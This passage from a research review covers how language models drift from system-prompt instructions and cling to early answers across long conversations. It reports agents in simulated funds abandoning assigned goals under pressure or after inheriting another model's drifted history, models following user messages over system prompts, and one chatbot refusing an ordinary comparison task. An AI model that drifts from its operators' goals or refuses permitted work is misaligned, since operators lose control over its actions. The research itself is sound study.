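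In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, drawn from a set of 100 that covered languages, characters, answer formats and facts to remember. To test adherence at a given round, they replaced the partner's message with a probe question and scored the new answer with a short program. For the instruction "Always reply in French", the probe question was what a tourist does in London, and the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

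Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B Chat followed its system prompt significantly less by the eighth round. It also gradually adopted its partner's instruction, which it could only pick up from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo drifted as well. Li and colleagues also tested a partner with no system prompt and concluded that the partner's instruction did not explain the drift.

They then measured how much attention each new token gave to the system prompt in one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B. Over 12 conversations, the share stayed almost constant within each of the model's replies but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Dilution alone would lower the share smoothly with every token, no matter who wrote it.

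Their geometric explanation is that attention adds up vectors with positive weights, so the tokens of a reply tend to stay within the narrow cone of directions that earlier tokens span. A user's message can add new directions and widen the cone. For a simplified transformer without feed-forward blocks or normalisation, they prove that generated tokens stay close to the original cone, and that random user tokens almost certainly widen it to the whole space once there are a little more than four of them for each coordinate of the vectors. For Llama 2 7B, that means over 16,000 tokens, four times what its context can hold. The cone could widen partly before then, but the proof doesn't explain why models follow the system prompt much less after only a few messages.

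Li and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that drift and falling attention occur together. They also measured attention in a single head of one model and scored behaviour in a different model.

Their remedy, split-softmax, raises attention to the system prompt while the model runs. If the prompt receives a share π of a head's attention, the method increases it to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and rescales the weights:

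α′ᵢ = αᵢ πᵏ / π for tokens in the system prompt

α′ᵢ = αᵢ (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π) for all other tokens

With k = 0.5, a prompt that received 4% of the attention now receives 20%. The method needs no training, but it requires access to the attention weights, so users of closed models can't apply it.

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two alternatives in Llama 2 70B Chat, using five system prompts. One alternative repeats the system prompt before the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the predictions. With all three methods, stronger settings improved adherence but lowered scores on the MMLU exam. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax matched or beat the other two. At settings that lowered MMLU scores by about 0.5, it worked best early in the conversation, while repetition worked better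 in later turns. Guidance helped greatly in the first round, but its effect then faded.

The success of split-softmax doesn't prove that lost attention causes drift, because extra attention could strengthen an instruction that had weakened for another reason. Similarly, speaking louder can help in a noisy room even if the speaker's voice never dropped.

### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing indefinitely. They measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which was given the same conversation and the original goal. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

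In one test, models rewrote a passage over eight turns. The instructions demanded exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user pushed for a conversational style and personal anecdotes. In another, models played customers with fixed goals who were dealing with a shop or an airline. Divergence went up and down in both tests but didn't keep growing. To describe this, Dongre and colleagues fitted the change from one turn to the next as

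Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b Dₜ

where Dₜ is the divergence at turn t. If b is negative, high divergence tends to fall again, and the average change is zero at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4.

The fit is weak evidence for a force that pulls the model back. Random fluctuation around a constant average also produces a b of about −1, because an unusually high value is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one. For Llama 3.1 70B, b was −1.05. When the 8B model received reminders, b was −2.44. Taken literally, this means that each deviation from the supposed equilibrium is followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the model would move further away each turn. Eight turns are probably too few to estimate these numbers. If GPT-4.1 drifted in the same way as the model under test, the measure also wouldn't detect the drift.

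In longer conversations, the decline slows but doesn't stop. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) asked four models to play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. The first two are much newer than the models in earlier studies, though not the strongest of late 2026. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54.

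Without any reminder, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. After the second rating it fell by about 2.4 points per interval, so roughly 8 points of the 20-point drop must have come between the first two ratings. It was still falling at the end. The subject matter may explain part of this decline, since a student who has already described losing their homework has less reason to mention it again.

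Leins and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Dongre and colleagues because a shop assistant's questions may keep reminding the simulated customer of its goal, whereas the friend never mentions the student's persona. They did not test this explanation.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested 11 models in conversations of 50 turns. The instructions came from real chats and concerned style, format, language or length, such as "Don't use any pronouns". A reply counted as a success only if it followed every instruction then in force. From the first turn to the last, the success rate fell as follows:

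| Instructions | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the first turn | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, in the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, then two more | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best of the 11. The fall of 63% exaggerates drift because replies had to satisfy one instruction at the start and three at the end. A model that follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently of the others, satisfies three at once only 73% of the time. Some of the other losses may have occurred because Canaverde and colleagues dropped the oldest part of any conversation that became too long for a model. An instruction from the first turn could then disappear entirely, as it does in StreamingLLM. Truncation can't explain the last row, where every active instruction was at most 15 turns old.

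These instructions came from the user, so the results show that a model can drift from early instructions even when no system prompt or other higher-ranking role is involved.

### Goal drift in agents

An agent takes many actions in a row, so a small departure from its goal can lead to further ones. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, and each stock served only one of these goals. The researchers used news stories and emails to press the agent towards the other goal, but never directly told it to switch.

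The drift score measures how much pressure reduces the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. With a system prompt that only stated the goal, scores for the four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a few sentences that called this the agent's only goal and told it to ignore the other goal nearly eliminated the drift. How clearly the prompt stated the goal therefore had a large effect on drift, even though the prompt's position stayed the same.

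A harder version told agents to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. They drifted more the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the switch, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, though, it sometimes failed to sell old ones.

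In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 steps, the newer models showed almost no drift, unlike the older GPT-4o mini. But when they took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved even further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

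The score in this study depends on what the fund owns, so a model that inherits the wrong stocks starts with a high score and has to sell them to lower it. In one version of the test, most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the inherited ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt told agents to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. Keeping the wrong stocks is a milder failure than buying them.

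Inherited drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency department, agents had to rank patients by insurance status despite pressure to rank them by medical need. Most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. This task involves fewer tools and choices than the fund task. With only five runs per condition, small differences between models may be due to chance.

### Separating length, competing text and roles

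Three causes could produce these results. Length alone could dilute the instruction's influence. Later text, from the user or the model itself, could compete with the instruction. The model may also not have learned to rank the system role reliably above the user role, in which case a long conversation only gives it more chances to fail. In ordinary chats, the amount of text and the number of conflicts grow together, so only controlled experiments can separate the causes.

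Arike and colleagues tested the effect of length by replacing the profit phase with an equally long user message that repeated one token. Models drifted much less than after a real profit phase, except on one measure for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and drift increased only slightly with length. Distance from the system prompt therefore explained little of the original drift. However, a repeated token may receive less attention than meaningful text, so this test may underestimate dilution.

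In a second test, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced all the agent's replies and actions with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random replies, which suggests that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier turns. But an agent that copies random strings can't trade, so it automatically receives the maximum drift score. The test therefore shows that earlier replies can override a system prompt, but not that agents copy goals. Most of the correlations with the original drift weren't statistically significant, and they call the result only suggestive.

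The inherited simulations give better evidence of competition. The same models that resisted drift for 30 steps of their own often failed to correct it after inheriting 30 steps of another model's mistakes. The length was similar and the system prompt was the same, so the difference must have come from the content of the history.

Menon and colleagues also rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, changing the goal from profit to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, as they had in their earlier actions. Messages that pressed for profit may have contributed, but the old goal was no longer in the system prompt. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually adopted the new goal.

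Dilution alone also can't explain what happens when an instruction is replaced during a conversation. Canaverde and colleagues replaced the user's instruction every five or ten turns. Each time, adherence returned to about its first-turn level, even after 40 turns, so a long context doesn't prevent a model from following a new instruction. But adherence then often fell faster than it had at the start. Dilution alone would make it fall more slowly, because the conversation grows about tenfold between turns 1 and 10 but by less than a quarter between turns 41 and 50. One possible explanation is that replies written under older instructions regain influence once the new instruction is no longer in the latest message.

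*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that compliance with a standing instruction depended more closely on how many functions the agent had written than on elapsed time or the number of turns. This is consistent with the agent's own output competing with the instruction, but each function also lengthens the context, which could also explain the result. In runs where the agent ignored the instruction early on, it still complied 55% of the time afterwards.

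A model that doesn't strongly rank the system prompt above user messages can fail to follow it before the conversation's length has any effect. Developers train models to obey the more privileged role when instructions conflict, and this ranking of roles is called the instruction hierarchy. Menon and colleagues cite work by Wallace and colleagues (2024) and Geng and colleagues (2025) that found models vulnerable when the hierarchy is weak. Menon and colleagues also tested the hierarchy by placing a user message with the opposite goal directly after the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while the Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user.

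How a model ranked system and user instructions predicted its drift poorly. Qwen3-235B came third in this test but often drifted in the others. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user in this test, but they resisted gradual pressure and adopted a rewritten system prompt at once. Resisting a direct counter-instruction and keeping to a goal over many steps therefore seem to be partly separate abilities, although eight models are too few for a reliable correlation.

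Conflict between the user and the system prompt can also make role training less effective over several turns. *IHDec* (2026) tested a method that marks each token with its role by adding a learned vector to it. Adherence to the system prompt was lower in multi-turn conversations than in single-turn ones, and lowest when the user contradicted the prompt twice. The paper links this to the conversation history, which reinforces the format the user asked for. Once the model uses that format, its own reply becomes another example of it.

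Together, these experiments suggest that competing text matters more than length, at least for agents. None of them varied the sink, so they can't show whether it affects drift. A more complete experiment would put the same instruction in the system role or the user role, follow it with neutral or conflicting text, and vary the length. Running it on otherwise similar models with and without gated attention would also test the sink's effect.

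### Repeating the instruction

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction later in the conversation. Leins and colleagues compared a two-sentence reminder of the persona with a full copy of its description. They inserted each either at three fixed points or whenever the symptom ratings had moved too far from their starting level. In a fifth condition, another model read the latest ratings and wrote a correction for the specific behaviours that had changed. The last column shows how much each method slowed the decline after the second rating:

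| Method | Final rating | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder, fixed points | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when needed | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed points | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, when needed | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, when needed | 18.9 | 87% |

The average ratings had all started between 26.2 and 27.5, so no method stopped the drift. Using monitoring to decide when to give reminders had no overall advantage over a fixed schedule, and it often led to more reminders. A full description worked somewhat better than a short reminder.

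Specific corrections worked best by a wide margin, but the comparison favours them because the model that wrote them was given the same ratings used to measure success. It could therefore tell the student exactly which symptoms to show. A fairer test would base the corrections on one scale and score the results on another. The method also needs four judges and an additional model, so it takes far more computation than pasting in a fixed text.

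Each reminder was visible for only one reply, and its effect faded quickly. The rating rose by an average of 0.8 points in intervals with a full description and fell by 5.2 in intervals without one. The second figure includes the steep fall at the start, which exaggerates the contrast. Increasing the number of full descriptions from three to five slowed the overall decline only slightly, from 2.19 to 2.12 points per interval. Keeping reminders in the context might make their effect last longer, but the study didn't test this.

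Dongre and colleagues found smaller benefits in their customer simulations. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's rating of the replies from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, however, their estimate of the long-run level of drift for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although they say that reminders consistently reduce this level.

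An instruction can also be repeated by placing it at both ends of a long prompt. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes earlier findings that models failed to satisfy many requirements at once, and that repeating the instruction at the end often restored compliance to 90–100%. If all attention scores were equal, a second copy of a 200-token prompt in a 50,000-token context would raise the prompt's share of non-sink attention only from 0.4% to 0.8%. A large improvement must therefore come mainly from the second copy's position or from how strongly later tokens match it.

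One extra copy of such a prompt takes up very little of a context of that length. Repeating it before each of 50 user messages adds 10,000 tokens, which use memory and leave less room for the conversation.

### Steering and training

A model can also receive the instruction through a separate channel that doesn't become diluted. *DIAL* (2026) adds a small network, called a steering adapter, that adjusts the model's internal vectors in one layer at every token. The adapter attends only to the instruction and to the 16 most recent vectors it has adjusted, so its attention isn't spread over more text as the conversation grows.

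The adapter's developers trained it only on single replies, but they report that it also has an advantage in conversations of several turns, where an instruction given once tends to lose its effect. With the adapter, Gemma 2 9B kept 96% to 99% of its normal speed when serving many requests at once. Strong adapter settings can make the text less coherent.

The adapter also can't replace the prompt when an instruction requires precise compliance. On a test of checkable rules, such as writing the answer in a particular format, Gemma 2 9B satisfied 72.8% of prompts with ordinary instructions and at most 53.8% with the adapter alone. Using both raised the figure to 77.4%. The test measured only single replies, so the gain in a long conversation could be larger or smaller.

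Training on long conversations addresses the problem more directly. Li and colleagues attribute drift to training models on continuous text or single exchanges and then using them in open-ended dialogue. Leins and colleagues cite Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), who reduced inconsistency by more than 55% by using reinforcement learning over several turns to reward models for staying in character. This method requires access to the weights and considerable computing power. Because it rewards consistency with a persona, the result doesn't show that the same training would make a model follow an operator's rule when a user objects.

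### Shortening the history

Restarting a conversation from a summary removes old text that dilutes the instruction and earlier replies that compete with it. But the summary may omit the instruction or carry over the drift away from it. Leins and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Robinette and colleagues in which summaries, repeated instructions and other methods improved compliance by up to 79%, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of summarising.

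Cutting off old text is simpler, but its measured benefit is modest. In *FronTalk* (2026), models build a web page over several turns, and the context can exceed 100,000 tokens. Reducing Claude 4 Sonnet's context limit from 30,000 tokens to 10,000 raised the model's two scores from 42.0 to 47.8 and from 52.1 to 54.2. When the model worked in a single turn, it scored 76.1 and 73.5. The shorter context recovered only a small part of the loss, perhaps because the cut also removed requirements the model still needed.

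A system that shortens the history therefore has to protect standing instructions. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a memory that retrieves the earlier exchanges most relevant to the current question and stores standing instructions separately. Without the separate store, the score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95. A search for text relevant to a question about unjust laws, for example, is unlikely to find an instruction to begin every reply with the letter "o".

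## How early answers and descriptions constrain what follows

System prompts often lose influence as a conversation grows, but a model's early answers can continue to influence its later ones too much. A wrong guess in the first reply may still affect the tenth, even after the user provides information that contradicts it.

### Why a first answer favours what fits it

A model continues a reply with the beginning already in its context, and in most training text, what comes later agrees with what came before. An essay that opens by blaming a war on grain prices usually goes on to discuss grain, and a worked solution that sets x to 7 keeps using 7. Once a model has written an answer, it therefore becomes more likely to support that answer and less likely to reject it.

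The same logic applies to mistakes. Suppose that 90% of training texts come from careful writers, who get 2% of their steps wrong, and 10% from careless ones, who get 40% wrong. The chance that the first step of a text is wrong is 5.8%. After one wrong step, the probability that the writer is careless is

0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.69

and the chance that the next step is also wrong rises to 28%. Each wrong step multiplies the odds of a careless writer by 20, while each right step multiplies them by only 0.61, so it takes about six right steps to offset one wrong one. A language model needn't carry out this calculation, but a good predictor of such texts would arrive at similar probabilities. The argument requires neither an attention sink nor a preference for early positions.

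Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect with a task that needs no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The team rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured how often it updated the total correctly at turn 100. They judged each update relative to the previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later updates count as wrong.

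With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, and found that larger models were no less prone to it. But recent models that reason before answering were not affected by the planted errors.

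### False claims that lead to more false claims

Zhang, Press and colleagues described a similar effect, which they called hallucination snowballing, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with a false claim. When asked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of these false claims; once a model had given a wrong answer, a false justification was a likely continuation.

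Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one unsupported claim follows another in long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but part of this increase is arithmetic. Even after a supported claim, the smallest model's next claim was unsupported 74% of the time, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35.

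For the larger model, that rate was 29%. The ratios imply that the rate after an unsupported claim was about 80% for the smallest model and 50% for the larger one. The gap between the two situations grew from about 6 to 21 percentage points, but the larger model made fewer false claims in both.

Neighbouring claims may also be wrong because they concern the same obscure subject. To control for this, Chakrabarti looked only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. Stronger evidence comes from an intervention in the text between an unsupported claim and the next claim. There, Chakrabarti compared the model's predictions with those of a stronger model and made tokens less likely when the two disagreed by an unusual amount. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. However, the stronger model may have supplied some of the missing knowledge,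 even though the method kept the average disagreement constant.

False claims that follow other false claims are also harder to detect. One common warning sign is high semantic entropy, which means that a model's answers differ widely in meaning when it answers repeatedly. In the Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for a false claim that directly followed another than for the first in a series. The mechanism predicts this drop, since the first claim narrows the range of likely continuations.

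### The first step of a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice a mistake and start again. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that these models often don't recover from an early mistake. They collected 64 attempts at each of 60 competition maths problems from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step and had the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average.

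A hard problem can cause both a bad start and a wrong answer, and grouping problems by difficulty removes only part of this link. Liao and colleagues therefore planted errors. They took the explanation from a correct solution, deleted the sentences that gave away the answer, and changed the remaining mentions of it by 1 or 10. They then inserted this text as the model's first step, followed by the word "Alternatively" to prompt another approach. The percentages of correct final answers were:

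| Model | Correct first step | Altered first step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 37.0 |

The planted errors clearly caused the loss, but its size may not be typical because each first step contained almost an entire solution, which is more persuasive than an ordinary opening. On the team's separate benchmark of flawed first steps, eight open models lost at most 11.4%. Qwen3-8B lost less accuracy than the DeepSeek model and wrote about 8,000 more tokens after the altered step, compared with about 1,100 more for DeepSeek. Longer reconsideration may have helped, although two models are too few to tell.

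### Requests revealed in pieces

In conversation, a model may give its first answer before the user has fully explained what they want. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this with 600 instructions for six tasks, including writing Python functions, solving maths problems and summarising documents. They split each instruction into pieces. In one problem, the model has to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. Another model played the user and revealed at most one more piece per turn.

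The team ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model received it all at once. Models kept 95.1% of their original score when they received the same pieces together as a list, so rewording the instruction explains little of the loss. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages made results much less reliable.

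Splitting the instructions mainly made models less consistent. For each instruction, the team compared a model's 90th-percentile score over ten runs with its 10th-percentile score. The higher score fell by an average of 16%, while the gap between the two more than doubled. Models could often still solve the task, but whether they did varied greatly from run to run. Reducing the randomness of sampling hardly helped. Even at the lowest temperature, GPT-4o's gap was about 30 points for split instructions, compared with 2.8 for complete ones, because a small difference in an early reply can change everything after it.

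Early answers were associated with worse results. In the code and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average if the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 if it waited until the last fifth. This comparison may overstate the benefit of waiting, because a conversation ended as soon as an answer was correct, which could make a successful first attempt count as late. Early assumptions also affected the final answers. Even correct programs were 27% longer when the instruction was split across the conversation than when it was given all at once.

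The loss disappeared when new information didn't affect earlier answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated a German document about equally well whether they received it all at once or two sentences at a time. A translation of the first two sentences rarely needs to change when the next two arrive, but a program may need a new design when the user adds a requirement.

In the conference version of the study, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) note that they scored each conversation by its best attempt. Models could make several attempts in split conversations but only one when given complete instructions, so the test probably understates the loss from splitting.

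Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a similar test on five models and counted only the final answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drops were:

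| Model | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.224 |

These are absolute differences, so they aren't comparable with the 39%. The two newest models lost less accuracy than GPT-4o, but all five lost some.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models get lost because of a gap between what users intend and how models interpret it, not because they lack capability. The high scores on complete lists support this argument, since they show that the models could do the tasks. The account is compatible with self-conditioning, because a misread intention can explain the first wrong assumption and self-conditioning can explain why it survives later messages.

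### How much earlier replies contribute

To isolate the effect of a model's own replies, Li and colleagues replayed split conversations with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged". The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering only about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the instructions. Most of the loss must therefore have another source, such as the difficulty of combining requirements from several messages, unless the artificial replies themselves lowered the score.

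The average effect is small, but individual effects were large in both directions. Removing earlier replies raised scores by 0.223 in tasks that required calls to other software, but lowered them by 0.133 in programming, where an earlier draft can be useful. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.149 lower without its replies. In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the replies with filler of the same length raised scores by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short replacement, so the effect doesn't come simply from a shorter context.

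Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong, and let the model rewrite the replies that followed. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements probably happened by chance, because each conversation had about six opportunities to improve and the results weren't fully repeatable. When the team ran 60 of the most effective replacements three times, 72% had the same kind of effect each time.

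The problem also appears in real conversations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 continue 150 logged chats and used another model to look for errors or habits carried over from earlier replies. The second model found them in 14.3% of 729 turns. In one example, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. The new code kept a setting from the old method, which introduced a bug.

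The earlier replies in this test came from the logs, not from GPT-5.2, so a model can continue mistakes it did not make. When Huang and colleagues replaced those replies with unrelated text of the same length, the mistakes disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This rules out length as the cause but is otherwise unsurprising, since a model can't repeat an error that is no longer in its context. In one retest, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as if it had written it.

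### First impressions and irrelevant numbers

Descriptions written by a user might constrain later judgements in the same way. In 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people who read a list of someone's traits formed an impression based mainly on the first ones. In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) adapted the experiment for three chatbots, using 200 pairs of job candidates. The two candidates in each pair had the same six traits, but one description began with the three positive traits and the other with the three negative ones.

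When both candidates appeared in one prompt, GPT-4o chose the one with the positive traits first 65.5% of the time and the other 31% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose each equally often, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet always refused to choose. When the chatbots rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5, the preference reversed:

| Higher rating | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
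| Positive traits first | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Negative traits first | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Equal | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

So these models did not generally form lasting first impressions. In the separate ratings, the last traits had more influence, perhaps because the list came at the very end of the prompt. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

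An early number can have a more consistent effect, known as anchoring. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put a sentence about a slot machine, containing an irrelevant number, before each of 100 factual questions. For one question, the correct answer was 27 days and the irrelevant number was 15 or 49. The model chose among nine answers, and the team compared its choice with the one it made when a row of X's replaced the number.

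Low numbers pulled the answers down and high numbers pulled them up in all four models tested. The largest effect was in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where a high number raised the average answer by 20% of the range of options, or about seven days for a range of 15 to 49 days. The shifts in Llama 3.1 8B were around 4%. The versions without instruction training also showed anchoring, so chatbot training isn't necessary for it.

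Owusu and colleagues also traced which connections inside each model carried the effect. Low and high numbers acted through nearly the same parts of the network, in the middle and later layers of Qwen and in earlier layers of Llama. The number always came before the question, so this doesn't show that an early position causes the effect. The study cites earlier work in which models followed an irrelevant number when they were unsure and resisted it when they were confident, whether or not their own answers were right. An opinion stated early might work differently from a random number, since it can also be evidence about the answer.

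Warning a model about anchoring may not be enough to prevent it. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes earlier tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in which changes to the prompt had limited success.

### When early framing yields

Restating the whole task helps, but less than starting again. Laban and colleagues tried two forms of repetition on four of their tasks. In one, the user restated every requirement in a final message. In the other, each new message repeated all the earlier ones. The average scores were:

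| How the model received the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a full restatement | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All pieces so far, repeated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

After the final restatement, the model had every requirement in a single message, as it did when all the pieces arrived together. Yet it scored 14 to 18 points lower, so the earlier conversation was still hurting its performance. Laban and colleagues advise users to have the model consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation, which removes the earlier history. Users should check that text first, since it may present one of the model's assumptions as a requirement.

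As a compromise, old replies can be shortened instead of removed. When Huang and colleagues replaced each reply with a one-sentence summary, another model often judged the new answers as good as or better than those written with the full history. Removing the replies completely made the answers slightly worse, because some requests refer back to them.

Explicit correction has had mixed results. In the most common kind of carry-over that Huang and colleagues found, the model followed an earlier answer instead of the user's latest instruction. But Canaverde and colleagues found that replacing an instruction restored adherence at once, though adherence soon fell again. Laban's simulated users only added details and never pointed out a wrong assumption. Users who point out the mistake might get better results than those who only supply the missing fact.

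Reasoning models ignored planted errors in the running totals, but o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as other models when requests arrived in pieces. This difference may be because the addition task gives the model everything it needs to calculate the next total, whereas a wrong assumption about a user's wishes can look like part of the request. Laban and colleagues also found that the two reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average, which leaves more room for assumptions. Reasoning also can't help much if the mistake is in the reasoning itself, as in the experiments on first steps.

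Preventing a premature answer may be easier than correcting one. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to wait for the whole request before answering, and then to answer as well as it did when the request came in a single message. Its accuracy on instructions split across messages rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. For reasoning models, Liao and colleagues generated 64 first steps, scored them with a separate model and continued only the most promising. This reduced computation by up to 70% without reducing accuracy, but it requires a reliable way to recognise a good start.

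### Why answers can persist while instructions fade

The persistence of early answers and the drift away from system prompts may have the same cause. One hypothesis is that early text keeps its influence as long as later text keeps repeating it. Each new draft of a program repeats the assumptions of the previous draft, so by the fifth turn the context may contain five versions of the same mistake, one of them very recent. But forty replies about cooking may contain nothing that reflects a system prompt's rule against giving legal advice, so the rule would lose influence.

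Several results fit this hypothesis. In the addition task, accuracy fell as the number of wrong replies in the history grew. Agents given a history of actions toward the wrong goal often kept pursuing it, even though the system prompt stated the right one. The simulated student's symptoms faded in conversations with a friend who never mentioned them. In the trait lists, where no later text repeated the first traits, first impressions were weak or absent.

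The experiment in which Li and colleagues replaced single replies is a more specific check. Because the model rewrote everything after the replaced reply, replacing an early one could also remove later copies of its mistake, while replacing a late one left the earlier copies in place. Early replacements should therefore help more, and they did, but only slightly. The correlation between a reply's position and the benefit of replacing it was −0.14.

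Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Canaverde and colleagues gave models rules about style, format and language. Every reply that follows such rules is another example of them, yet adherence still declined. Perhaps a single lapse gives the model a competing example to follow, in which case repetition protects an instruction only until the first mistake.

A direct test would be to put a rule in the system prompt and an assumption in the first reply, then add equally long replies that repeat them, contradict them or discuss something else. If repetition explains why one lasts longer than the other, both should lose influence at similar rates when later replies mention neither.

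The attention sink is unlikely to explain the effects of altered replies. Outcomes changed when researchers altered the replies but left the first token in place. In Qwen3-14B, the amount of attention a reply received also didn't distinguish replies that mattered from those that didn't. A sink could still affect how strongly a model relies on its earlier text, but none of these experiments varied the sink.

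## Refusals decided in the first tokens, and resistance to jailbreaks

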